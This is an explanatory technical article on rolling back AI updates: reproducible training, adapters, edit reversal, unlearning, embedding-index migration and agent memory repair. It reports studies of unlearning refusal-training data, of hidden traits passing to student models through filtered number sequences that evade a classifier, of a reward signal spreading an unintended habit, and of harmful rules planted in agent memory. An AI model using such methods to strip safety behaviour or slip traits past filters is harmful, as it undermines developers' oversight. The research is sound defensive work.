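Large models train on many chips at once, which makes a training run harder to repeat exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Chips do many additions in parallel, and different hardware groups them differently.

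Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, made the training of a model with 1.61 billion weights repeatable by fixing the order of every sum and making the order of the data independent of the number of chips. The run covered 400 billion tokens and took about 28 days on 48 GPUs. Training this way was about five times slower than with standard optimised software. Anyone can now repeat any of the run's 80,957 steps on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. Repeating the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so they want many volunteers to check different steps. Their aim is to let outsiders verify how the model was made, and they didn't remove any data.

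In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a team at Google has several groups of chips each train their own copy of the model, while a central program regularly merges parts of the copies. The program doesn't wait for slow or broken groups, so the result depends on which groups were ready at each moment. The system records this on what the team calls a tape, which it can follow to repeat the same merges and reproduce the training bit for bit. The team also used artificial tapes to study how training copes with hardware failures.

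| Work | Training run | Hardware | What can be repeated exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdullah X | 2.8 billion weights, 20,256 pieces of text | 1 GPU | A short run with examples removed |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion weights, 400 billion tokens | 48 GPUs | Any single step, even on different hardware |
| *Decoupled DiLoCo* | 5 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | 8 groups of chips | A run with the same merges and failures |

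None of these projects removed data from a model's original training. Donaghy and colleagues' method could probably be adapted to do this on a cluster like the one they used. But to remove scattered data, a developer would pay about five times the normal price for nearly the whole run, so retraining with standard software would be cheaper.

### Adapters as switches

A developer can avoid replay by keeping an update separate from the other weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the original ones stay frozen. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the widely used type called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It replaces a table of weights W₀ with

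W = W₀ + sBA,

where B and A are two much smaller tables and s is a number that sets the strength of the change. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a typical adapter, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many.

Training doesn't change W₀, so removing BA restores the original model exactly. An adapter therefore works like a feature flag, but it can be more selective. Nief and colleagues switched adapters on for one word of a prompt and off for all the others while a model was writing its answer.

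Removing an adapter is safe only if later updates don't depend on it. In the earlier one-weight model, with the original weight frozen at 0, an adapter trained toward 10 learns +5. If the developer leaves it on while training a second adapter toward 4, the second learns −0.5. Switching off the first adapter then leaves the model at −0.5, the same wrong answer as before.

If the developer switches off the +5 adapter before training toward 4, the new adapter learns +2. The model is then at 2 whenever the +5 adapter is off, which is correct. With both on, however, the model is at 7, whereas training the two in sequence would have given 4.5. The developer can remove such adapters independently but hasn't trained them to work together, and so has to test the combinations that users will get, as with feature flags.

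SISA, a method Abdullah X describes, separates whole models in a similar way. It divides the training data into parts, trains a model on each part and combines the models' answers. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model that saw it. The drawback is having to run several models to answer each request.

If a developer adds an adapter's values permanently to W₀ and then continues training, the developer can no longer just switch the adapter off. Removing it then poses the same problem as subtracting any other earlier update from the weights.

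### Subtracting an update or reversing an edit

Many developers will have neither a replay log nor separate adapters, but they may have checkpoints from before and after a stage of fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. They can subtract the difference between these two checkpoints from the current weights. If the fine-tuning was the most recent change, this restores the earlier checkpoint. If more training followed, this is the same mistake as subtracting 5 in the one-weight model.

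Subtracting only part of the difference may come closer. Subtracting half would have been exactly right in the one-weight model. In a real model, the right fraction would vary from weight to weight. The developer could calculate it only by comparing the current model with one retrained without the update, and could then just use the retrained model.

Small, deliberate edits are easier to reverse. Researchers can change one fact in a model, such as who runs a company, by directly adjusting a few of its weight matrices. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that someone who has only the edited weights can work out the new fact and restore the model's original answers. The method breaks the edited matrix into components and rebuilds it without the strongest ones, which contain most of the edit.

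*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to reverting a single commit, because it reverses chosen edits while largely preserving the others. The method depends on the edits remaining distinguishable inside the table, which, according to the paper, should hold only when there are a moderate number of them. Ordinary training is much harder to reverse selectively because thousands of examples leave overlapping changes throughout the model.

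### Approximate unlearning

Another option is to train the model further so that it loses what it learned from the unwanted data. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to increase the model's error on that data instead of reducing it.

The one-weight model shows how unlearning can go wrong. Suppose two such models see the same data in different orders. One trains toward 10 and then 4, and ends with its weight w at 4.5. The other trains toward 4 and then 10, and ends at 6. The developer wants to remove the training toward 10, which should leave both at 2. Each unlearning step pushes w away from 10 by half its distance from 10.

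| Unlearning steps | Trained toward 10, then 4 | Trained toward 4, then 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 2 | −2.375 | 1 |

The model that trained toward 10 first should stop after one step, when it is close to 2, and the other should stop after two steps. The unwanted data is the same for both, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop. The gap between the models also grows by half with every step, from 1.5 to 2.25 to 3.375.

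*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of this result. The proof is for linear models with many weights, trained in two stages. If two such models go through the stages in opposite orders, gradient ascent eventually makes the difference between their predictions grow exponentially, so at least one of them must fail to match a model retrained without the unwanted data. The proof doesn't cover methods that also use the data the developer wants to keep, or that prepare for unlearning during training.

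Yu and colleagues then tested language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on the same four sets of data, one of which taught it to refuse harmful requests. This safety data came first, second, third or last. They applied the same unlearning procedure to the safety data in every model and measured how much less likely refusals became. With gradient ascent on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 if the safety data had come first, but by only 2.9 if it had come last. The drop in the models' school mathematics scores also varied by more than 20 percentage points with the order.

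In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning had the least effect when the safety data had come last in training. Unlearning may therefore work poorly on a team's most recent update, but the team can usually restore the checkpoint saved before it.

Behaviour that seems gone can also return. Abdullah X cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which models could sometimes quickly relearn what they had apparently forgotten. Another 2025 study, by Du and colleagues, found that private information can still leak from a model after unlearning. A developer who relies on unlearning should therefore retest the model after any further training.

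### Influence that survives in generated data

Developers often train models on text written by other models. If a bad update affects a model's writing, and developers train a second model on that writing, removing the update from the first model does not change the second.

The obvious remedy is to search the generated text for signs of the bad behaviour and delete whatever turns up. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found an effect that can defeat this, which they called subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated part of their work. The experiment has four steps:

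1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a system prompt that says it loves a certain animal, such as owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue thousands of sequences of numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a student, which is a fresh copy of the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining sequences and ask it to name its favourite animal.

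The student model often names the teacher's favourite, even though it was trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found that code and written-out reasoning could also transmit traits, and that these could be harmful tendencies as well as preferences.

van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect and also tried other preferences. In one case, the student named the teacher's favourite politician in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student that had trained on numbers from an ordinary model. They also trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5, so a filter of that kind would be almost useless.

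The effect doesn't always occur. Ministral 8B, one of the three models van der Weijden and colleagues tested, showed almost no effect, and some students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite. According to Nief and colleagues, the effect disappears when a developer fine-tunes all the weights instead of using LoRA. It also depends on the prompt. One student that had acquired a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when given the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, compared with 9% for the original model. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

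Other research suggests that the effect isn't limited to numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher paraphrase ordinary text. Students trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer the teacher's favourite animal, and the preference could pass to students even when the text expressed dislike of that animal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transmission in all eight new tasks tested, though not for every animal, and presents a method that can identify and prevent transmission without making the student worse at its task.

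A trait can persist through many generations of models, each trained on the previous one's output. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained a teacher model to favour owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the teacher's number sequences. They continued for ten generations, training each fresh copy on the previous copy's numbers, and repeated the process with three different teachers in all. When asked to choose an animal, the teachers mentioned owls every time, the first generation in 56% of answers, and the tenth in 21%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. Vo and colleagues had picked two of the three teachers because most of their answers passed the number filter, so the trait might fade faster in a typical chain.

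Vo and colleagues also found that an ordinary test can make the trait seem gone when it isn't. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation student models never mentioned owls in 180 answers. But the numbers they calculated internally while reading a question had still shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. When the researchers added the students' shift to an untouched copy of the original model, that copy began to mention owls, even without the system prompt.

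A bad update can also influence models trained on the affected model's output, so a developer who wants to remove it needs a record of those models. Exact replay removes this influence only if the developer also marks as unwanted the examples that the affected model generated. For a model like Cursor's Composer, which learns from its own sessions with users, those examples could include nearly everything collected since the update.

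OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trait that spread through its models. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. The company traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. A reward signal meant to encourage the personality had been scoring answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

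OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit also grew when the prompt was absent. The company explains that a habit rewarded in one situation can spread to others during training, and that reusing a model's answers as training data strengthens it. OpenAI found many examples containing the two words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It didn't measure how much of the increase came from reused answers and how much directly from the reward.

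In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Filtering out words is easier than filtering out a hidden preference, but it still takes some judgement. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

The changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The model mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction not to mention the creatures to the prompt for Codex, its programming agent, and published a command for users who wanted the mentions back.

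## What happens to stored embeddings and notes when the model that reads them is changed back?

When a team restores an older model, that model has to work with the data its successor stored. This may include embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs use to search large collections of text, and one embedding model can't use another's. It may also include notes that a language model wrote for its own later use. An older model can read those notes, but it may get less out of them than the model that wrote them.

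### Why an embedding model acts as a schema

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A search program embeds every document once and stores the vectors in an index. When someone enters a query, the program embeds it with the same model and returns the documents with the closest vectors.

Suppose a model represents each text with just two numbers, the first for how much the text is about animals and the second for how much it is about money. A page about cats gets (0.9, 0.1) and a page about mortgages gets (0.1, 0.9). A second model uses the same two numbers in the opposite order, so it turns the query "kitten" into (0.1, 0.9). A program that searches the first model's index with those numbers will return the page about mortgages. Real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers, which have no such simple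 meanings.

The embedding model therefore acts as a schema, because it determines what each stored number means. A database can enforce an ordinary schema, for example by rejecting a word in a column of numbers, but it can't detect which model produced a vector. According to Neo4j's *Migrate to a new embedding model*, a guide for a database that holds AI agents' memories, the software checks only that vectors have the right length. If two models produce vectors of the same length, vectors from either will pass, and searches will run but return poor results.

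Replacing the model therefore requires a backfill of the whole index, and the team needs the original text of every document to do it.

### Rebuilding the index

The usual method is a blue-green rebuild. Qdrant, a vector database company, describes the steps. The team creates an empty second index for the new model and adds each incoming document to both indexes, embedding it with each index's own model. Meanwhile, a background job embeds the existing documents with the new model and adds them to the new index, skipping any already there so that it doesn't overwrite a newer version. When the job finishes, the team switches searches to the new model and the new index together.

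If a user deletes a document before the job copies it, there is nothing to delete in the new index, and the job may add the document afterwards. Qdrant advises teams to pause deletions during the rebuild or write extra code to handle them.

Rebuilding the index for a very large collection is slow. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, estimates that embedding a billion items would take one GPU three to six weeks. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use a new model with the old index.

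### Adapters and the right baseline

An adapter is a small function that translates the new model's query vectors into the old model's format. In the two-number example, it would swap the numbers. To train one, Vejendla embedded 20,000 documents with both models and adjusted the adapter so that its translation of each document's new vector was as close as possible to that document's old vector. The best adapters for text recovered 98 to 99% of the recall of full re-embedding, and the simplest, which only rotates the vectors, recovered 95 to 97%. The adapters added less than 10 microseconds to each search.

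Recall here is the share of relevant documents that appear in a search's top ten results. Vejendla counted a document as relevant if a search with the new model, on a fully rebuilt index, ranked it among the closest to the query. Recall therefore measures how well an adapter reproduces the new model's results.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, used documents that human judges had marked as relevant. They also compared adapters with the old model, which a team could simply keep. In one test, they upgraded from a model called MiniLM to one called bge-base, with a million passages and 3,490 test queries. MiniLM had a recall of 0.8335 and bge-base 0.8805. To do as well as MiniLM, an adapter therefore needed

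0.8335 / 0.8805 ≈ 94.7%

of the new model's recall. The best of five types of adapter reached 64%, a recall of about 0.56. Users would have had much better results if the team had changed nothing.

Zhao and colleagues tested adapters on 15 pairs of models. The adapters beat the old model on only one pair, an upgrade between two sizes of the same model. The gain was at most 0.0044, less than the 0.005 they had set as the smallest difference worth counting.

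The gap between the two studies probably has several causes. Vejendla's main text tests used a different pair of models, and when the old model was much simpler, the best adapter recovered only 71.5%. Vejendla's test queries were also documents, like the adapters' training data, while Zhao and colleagues used real search queries. But Zhao and colleagues also tried training adapters on queries and reported the best result, so the type of query can't explain the whole gap.

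The score also depends on which documents count as relevant. On the MiniLM pair, 21.5% of bge-base's top ten results were not in MiniLM's top 50. By Vejendla's measure, MiniLM would therefore score at most 78.5% on that pair. Vejendla doesn't report the old model's own score, so readers can't tell whether an adapter that scored 99% was better than not upgrading.

Both sets of results can be right. For two closely related code-search models, Zhao and colleagues' adapter reached 98% of the new model's recall, which is within Vejendla's range, while the old model reached 99.9%.

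There is also reason to expect adapters to struggle against this baseline, because they learn to produce the vectors that the old model would have produced. A perfect adapter would return exactly the old model's search results, so an adapter can do better only if its errors happen to help.

### Letting the old index propose candidates

Another shortcut, window re-ranking, uses both models for each search. The program uses the old model and index to find, say, the 50 most promising documents. It then embeds any of those not yet embedded with the new model and re-ranks all 50 using the new embeddings. A background job gradually embeds the remaining documents.

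On the MiniLM pair, this brought recall to within 0.0023 of the new model's. The program had embedded 26.4% of the collection by the time it finished answering the test queries. Each search could take longer, because embedding 50 documents took 31 to 187 milliseconds on one GPU, depending on the model.

A team can estimate this work in advance. If every query drew K documents at random from a collection of N, the expected share of the collection embedded after m queries would be

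1 − (1 − K/N)^m.

With K = 50, N = 1,000,000 and m = 6,980, this comes to 29.5%. Zhao and colleagues prove that the expected share cannot exceed this. The measured shares were 25 to 27%, because some documents appear in the results of many queries.

With either shortcut, a team that wants to retire the old index must eventually complete the full backfill, embedding every document with the new model. Vejendla likewise describes this work as deferred rather than eliminated. The team could keep the old index forever, but it would have to keep maintaining it.

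### Going back to the old index

Both studies tested upgrades, not returns to the old model. After a blue-green rebuild the old index still exists, but it will be out of date if the program has written only to the new index since the switch. If a collection gains 100,000 documents a day and the team goes back to the old model after seven days, the old index will lack 700,000 documents. Searches will run without errors but won't find them. The old index will also contain documents that users have since deleted, and old versions of those they have edited.

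Under Qdrant's blue-green instructions, the team stops writing to the old index after the switch and keeps a snapshot of it for a rollback, so the snapshot lacks any data added after the switch. Zilliz's *Migrate to a New Embedding Model* has the team keep writing both old and new vectors until the end of a rollback window, whose length the team chooses in advance. The table shows how to roll back at each stage.

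| Stage | New documents go to | Searches use | To return to the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backfill | Both indexes | Old index | Stop writing to the new index |
| Rollback window | Both indexes | New index | Switch searches back |
| After the window | New index | New index | Bring the old index up to date, then switch |
| After deleting the old index | New index | New index | Embed the whole collection again |

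Changing an index's embedding model follows the expand and contract pattern, but in a different order from AWS's two-phase deployment, where the team updated readers first. Query vectors from one model can't be compared with document vectors from another, so the team has to change the writers first and switch searches only when every document has a new vector. Once the team has retired the old vectors and the old model, going back takes "a new migration rather than a traffic switch", according to Zilliz.

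Switching models has to include switching everything that depends on the model. For example, some programs ignore any match below a certain similarity score, and Zilliz advises choosing a new threshold for the new model. A team that returns to the old model must also restore the old threshold.

Writing to both indexes for a week means embedding 700,000 documents a second time. A team that writes only to the new index avoids this work unless it rolls back, in which case it has to embed those documents for the old index before that index is complete. How long that would take is uncertain because Vejendla gives two estimates for embedding a million items, about 100 GPU-hours in one place and 0.5 to 1 in another. The missing documents would take one GPU about 70 hours at the slower rate and less than 45 minutes at the faster one. Vejendla's claim that an adapter cuts this computation more than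 100-fold depends on the slower rate.

Bringing the old index up to date also requires the old model. If the provider has withdrawn it, the team can't embed the missing documents. It can't embed users' queries either, so even a complete old index would be of little use.

Reverting is harder if the backfill replaced the old vectors and the team stops halfway. Neo4j warns that restoring the old settings would then leave a mixture of vectors from both models, so the team should restore a backup as well. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, measured how such a mixture affected accuracy during an upgrade between two versions of one embedding model. An AI agent used the index to answer questions about its past work. Replacing all the vectors raised its accuracy by 11.90 percentage points, but replacing half of them raised it by only 4.96. *PoTAS* (2026)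 reports that results for searches matching text with images got sharply worse at the start of the backfill and recovered slowly.

Window re-ranking might also work in reverse, although neither Vejendla nor Zhao and colleagues tried it. The new index, which is complete, would supply candidates for the old model to rank. Only the last week's documents would lack old vectors, so the program would have little to embed. But if the team is reverting because the new model overlooks relevant documents, those documents would be missing from the candidates.

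### Notes that another model wrote

Goyal and Ray also tested how well a language model can use another model's notes. They wrote 48 artificial histories of an agent's work, with 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so neither model could have learned them in training. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, condensed each history into notes. Each model then answered the questions, once from its own notes and once from the other's.

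Switching to the other model's notes raised accuracy by 9.91 points for one model and lowered it by 13.28 for the other. Qwen probably wrote the better notes, since in an earlier check its notes kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence, compared with 64.5% for Llama's. Most errors came from information the writer had left out, which no reader could recover. If a newer model takes better notes than its predecessor, the predecessor might therefore do better with those notes than with its own.

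Which model wrote the notes made almost no difference when the models recorded facts in a fixed format, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date. But such a format can hold only the kinds of facts its designers planned for.

Written advice on how to do a task is more likely to suit one model better than another. Two studies compared a model's performance with no memories, with another model's memories and with its own. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved.

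| Study | Model | No memories | Another model's | Its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.1 | 55.0 (Qwen 2.5 32B) | 59.8 |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 51.5 | 52.8 (Qwen3-Coder) | 54.3 |
| Kim and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6 | 50.1 (GPT-5-mini) | 51.1 |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder | 40.2 | 41.3 (GPT-5-mini) | 41.3 |

*MemCollab* (Chang, Wu et al., 2026) found that a small model did worse with a larger model's memories than with none. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang et al., 2026) found small gains for coding agents, mostly from general habits such as testing a change before submitting it. Most of these differences are only a point or two. *SkillGen* (2026) covers more combinations of models and tasks, 120 in all. A procedure generated from another model's work made results worse than no procedure in 30% of these combinations and improved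 them by more than 5 points in 42%.

*Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines why a procedure can help one model and harm another. It tests skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. With Anthropic's spreadsheet skill, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 59.0% to 67.5%, but the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 48.0% to 39.5%. Across all the paper's tests, skills made weaker models do worse in six of eight cases.

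Lan and colleagues' explanation is that the stronger model fills in steps the instructions leave out, such as inspecting a file first and checking the result afterwards. In one case, a weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini, stopped once the spreadsheet had recalculated without errors and never reopened the file to look at the cells it had changed. When the researchers added such steps to the spreadsheet skill, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate rose to 51.5% and GPT-5.4's rose to as much as 81.3%. However, GPT-5.4 wrote none of the original skills, so the experiment doesn't show what a model leaves out when it writes for itself.

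Conversely, a newer model might delete notes that its predecessor would need after a rollback. In *WikiSkill* (2026), a small model's procedures included workarounds for its own weaknesses, such as keeping each Python command to a single line, and these held back a stronger model. A newer model tidying up such notes could reasonably remove the workarounds.

These studies provide little evidence about rollbacks. None of them let a newer version of a model build up notes for weeks and then gave those notes to the previous version. Most compare models of different sizes or from different companies. *SkillAdam* (2026) comes closer, because it developed procedures on GPT-5.5 and gave them unchanged to GPT-5.4-mini. On average, the older model scored about 81% as high as GPT-5.5. But it is also smaller and would probably have scored lower anyway, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the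 procedures.

*RPMem* (2026) tests switching from a larger model to a smaller one partway through a series of conversations, with memory stored as numbers instead of text. The smaller model answered 76% of questions correctly when the component that updates the memory came from the larger model, and 86% when that component had been trained for the smaller one throughout. The switch also required adapting the part that connects the memory to the model, which written notes don't need.

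Before it needs to roll back, a team can run the missing test itself by giving its known-good model a copy of the newer model's notes. If the older model does badly, the team could have it write new notes from the original conversations, if those still exist. Goyal and Ray tried such repairs after a change of model, aiming for at least 90% of the accuracy that the new model had with its own notes. Repairs that used only the inherited notes failed for all 48 histories. Repairs that used the original records succeeded for 34 of the 48 in one of the two directions.

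## Can an agent's memory be returned to an earlier state?

An agent's notes can be wrong as well as hard for another model to use. A team that finds a bad entry can restore a snapshot of the memory from before the agent wrote it, but this also discards everything useful the agent has saved since. The team can instead try to remove or correct only the bad entry and everything the agent derived from it. This selective repair is much harder because someone has to find all the derived entries.

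### A temporary rule saved as a permanent one

*MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a company's invoices. On May 30 it reads a document describing a temporary way to pay a supplier, valid through June 30. It saves the payment details but not the end date. On July 13 it uses the saved details to send a payment to an account no longer in use.

Suppose the agent had also copied the rule into a summary of all its suppliers on June 5, then used that summary on June 12 to write a step-by-step procedure for paying invoices. The table shows what would be left in its memory after each of three possible fixes.

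| Entry | Restore the May 29 snapshot | Delete only the rule | Selective repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval limit for invoices (May 10) | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Payment rule (May 30) | Gone | Gone | Corrected to show its end date |
| Summary of suppliers (June 5) | Gone | Still gives the old account | Rewritten |
| Payment procedure (June 12) | Gone | Still uses the old account | Rewritten |
| New contact at another supplier (June 20) | Gone | Kept | Kept |

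Deleting only the rule might not prevent the next mistaken payment, because the agent could still follow the procedure. Restoring the snapshot removes all three faulty entries, but it also removes more than 400 useful notes if the agent saves ten a day. The agent could then read the same document again and repeat its mistake. None of the three fixes recovers the July 13 payment.

### Restoring a snapshot

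Chen and colleagues' experiments show that restoring a snapshot is practical. They ran two tests on each faulty memory, both from the same starting point, so they had to save and restore the contents of several memory systems. OpenClaw, an agent program, keeps its memory in text files and searches them with an index, so they copied the files and rebuilt the index after each restoration. For a system that stores links between entries, they also checked that no link pointed to a missing entry.

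Restoring an agent's memory files may not be enough if the agent is already running. Hermes, another agent program, copies its notes into the system prompt when a session starts, so later changes to the notes take effect only in the next session. A team that restored Hermes's memory would also have to restart any open sessions. Some designs, such as the one in *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), save memory in the same snapshot as the rest of the agent's state, so that both are restored together.

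### Finding what came from a bad entry

Selective repair depends on provenance, a record of where each entry came from. If every derived entry lists the entries the agent used to write it, a program can mark every entry that lists the bad one, then every entry that lists those, and so on. In the invoice example, the program would mark the summary written from the rule, then the procedure written from the summary, and would leave the new contact unmarked.

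*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works this way. It first withdraws all the marked entries so that the agent can't use them during the repair. It then tries to rebuild them from sources that are still valid, for example by recalculating saved results and rewriting summaries and procedures. The agent can use an entry again only if it passes a set of tests and the system has already repaired any affected entries it depends on.

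In tests on two sets of agent tasks, six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries in use after a source became invalid. MemoRepair left none, but this follows from its design. It withdraws every entry that the provenance record traces to the invalid source, and the tests gave it a complete record.

MemoRepair rebuilt fewer than half of the entries it had classed as potentially repairable. After a source was corrected, it restored 45.1% of them in one collection and 33.1% in the other. After a source was deleted, it restored 22.4% and 5.1%. Deletion is harder to repair because it leaves no replacement to work from. Many of the derived entries in the second collection needed the deleted source as an input.

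The method is also very sensitive to gaps in the record. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links between entries, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed in use. When they removed 5%, 61.8% did. Small losses add up quickly because a single missing link can stop the program from reaching everything further down the chain. If an entry is connected to the bad one by a chain of n links, and each link is missing with probability p, the chance that the program fails to reach it is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for rare faults in a canary. With n = 19, this gives 17% for p = 0.01 and 62% for p = 0.05, close to the measured results. Real memories have branches as well as chains, so this doesn't mean that a typical entry was 19 steps away.

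Some agents also keep learned skills as adapter weights, and for these agents, repairing the stored entries was not enough. Repair alone raised a score for how well the adapter suppressed the withdrawn information from 8.7% to only 12.5%. When Zhao and colleagues also applied approximate unlearning, the score reached 86.4%.

### Which links matter

A system may not need to record every link between a conclusion and the notes that support it. Suppose an agent's notes say that warehouses A and B both have stock, and the agent concludes that a delivery can go ahead because stock in either one is enough. The system can record only the link to B, because the conclusion still holds if the note about A turns out to be wrong. If the note about B is later corrected, the system checks the conclusion again using the current notes on both warehouses.

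In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by giving an agent 24 facts about an imaginary supply chain, six of them wrong. The agent saved yes-or-no conclusions based on the facts, and the researchers later corrected the errors. On a set of questions affected by outdated conclusions, the agent answered 90.7% correctly when those conclusions stayed in its memory and 99.6% when the researchers removed them.

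Chae and colleagues had a language model record which memory entries supported each conclusion. When a fact was corrected, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on it needed repair. In the longest chains of reasoning, the recorded links led to only about half of the dependent conclusions, but to at least 95% of those that needed repair. Random links, matched for number and accuracy, led to about two-thirds of those that needed repair.

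This helps to explain why the missing links did so much damage in Zhao and colleagues' test. They removed links at random, whereas the language model mostly left out links that made no difference. They also counted every affected entry that stayed in use, even if a repair would not have changed it.

The saving depends on conclusions having more support than they need. Chae and colleagues also tested questions that the agent answers by looking up one fact and using it to find the next. For these questions, 94 to 100% of dependent entries changed when an earlier fact did, so a system could safely leave out very few links. If a person asks a company to delete their data, the company may need to find every entry derived from it, including those that are still true.

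Recording links can also use more tokens than it saves. One language model used about 100,000 tokens per test run to identify the links, while making fewer repairs saved only about 2,100 to 2,500. Where ordinary code could work out the links from the agent's rules, storing them took just 384 bytes per run.

### What summarizing removes

Provenance is hardest to keep when an agent summarizes its notes. A program can record that a summary came from entries 1 to 40, but usually not which sentence came from which entry. If entry 17 is wrong, the safe course is to rewrite the whole summary from the other 39 entries, which is impossible if the system deleted them to save space.

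Repeated summaries make the problem worse. If an agent writes each week's summary from the previous one, every old entry soon feeds into the current summary and whatever the agent writes from it. Even with a complete record of provenance, the team would then have to mark most of the memory for repair because of one bad entry, and restoring a snapshot might work just as well.

A summary can also combine facts so that nobody can separate them again, just as the shop in the earlier example could not recover Mary Ann Smith's first name. If the invoice agent writes "suppliers often change their accounts", a reader can't tell whether the temporary payment rule was part of the evidence.

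Ding and colleagues point out that a summary can do well on recall tests even after losing its sources, so those tests won't reveal the loss. They cite a 2026 study by Kwon in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion without its source did worse than an empty memory. The remedy was to save the source first.

Less drastic reorganization can also leave changes behind. When an agent adds a note to A-MEM, one of the memory systems Chen and colleagues tested, a language model may update the links and labels of similar notes. Deleting the new note later would not necessarily change those labels back.

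### How common rollback is

The 27 works that offered rollback, out of the 435 in Ding and colleagues' June 2026 survey, cover three different operations:

- reverting a stored fact or a summary
- cancelling the completed steps of a partly finished task, as a saga does
- undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment.

Ding and colleagues consider the last of these the rarest and the most important.

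The count of 27 is imprecise. When two people independently classified a sample of 236 works, they agreed on only 11 of the 19 that at least one of them had marked as offering rollback. But 269 works dealt with retrieving stored information, so rollback would still be much less common than retrieval even if the true count were several times higher. Ding and colleagues also searched specifically for work on recovery, so they are less likely to have missed a large body of research. The share of works offering rollback rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026. None of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded after a memory had been corrupted, or what resources it required.

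Current systems also do badly at the simpler task of noticing that one change affects other facts. *MEME* (2026) includes two tests of this. In the first, the agent has been told a rule for how one fact changes when another does. In the second, it has no such rule and should recognise that it no longer knows the affected fact. For example, if a user who takes the number 12 bus to work moves house, the agent shouldn't assume that the user still takes that bus. According to Ding and colleagues, systems scored 3% on the first test and 1% on the second.

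### Asking an agent to repair its own memory

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues published success rates for selective repair. They tested 24 combinations of two agent programs, four memory systems and three language models, each on 310 cases. In every case they tried to get a harmful rule into the agent's memory. If the rule was stored, they asked the agent to check its memory against reliable documents and to correct or delete only what was unsafe, without telling it which entry was bad.

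A language model judged each repair by comparing the memory's contents before and after, rather than relying on the agent's own account. Its verdicts across the benchmark agreed with those of two human reviewers about 91% and 92% of the time.

On average, the agents removed or neutralised the bad rule in 86.3% of cases, but they kept all the good memories that the researchers had listed in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. In another 30.2%, they removed or neutralised the bad rule but lost something they should have kept. A test that checked only for deletion would have counted these cases as successes.

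The table shows the share of successful repairs, with the range across the three language models.

| Memory system | With OpenClaw | With Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own notes | 46–88% | 37–51% |
| Mem0 | 35–86% | 32–62% |
| Mem0 with links between entries | 39–87% | 32–55% |
| A-MEM | 88–93% | 21–49% |

A-MEM had both the best and the worst results, so a team can't choose a memory system by its reputation for repair and has to test it with the agent and language model it will use. The results also depended on the language model. GPT-5.5 was the best model for all four memory systems with OpenClaw, but for only two with Hermes.

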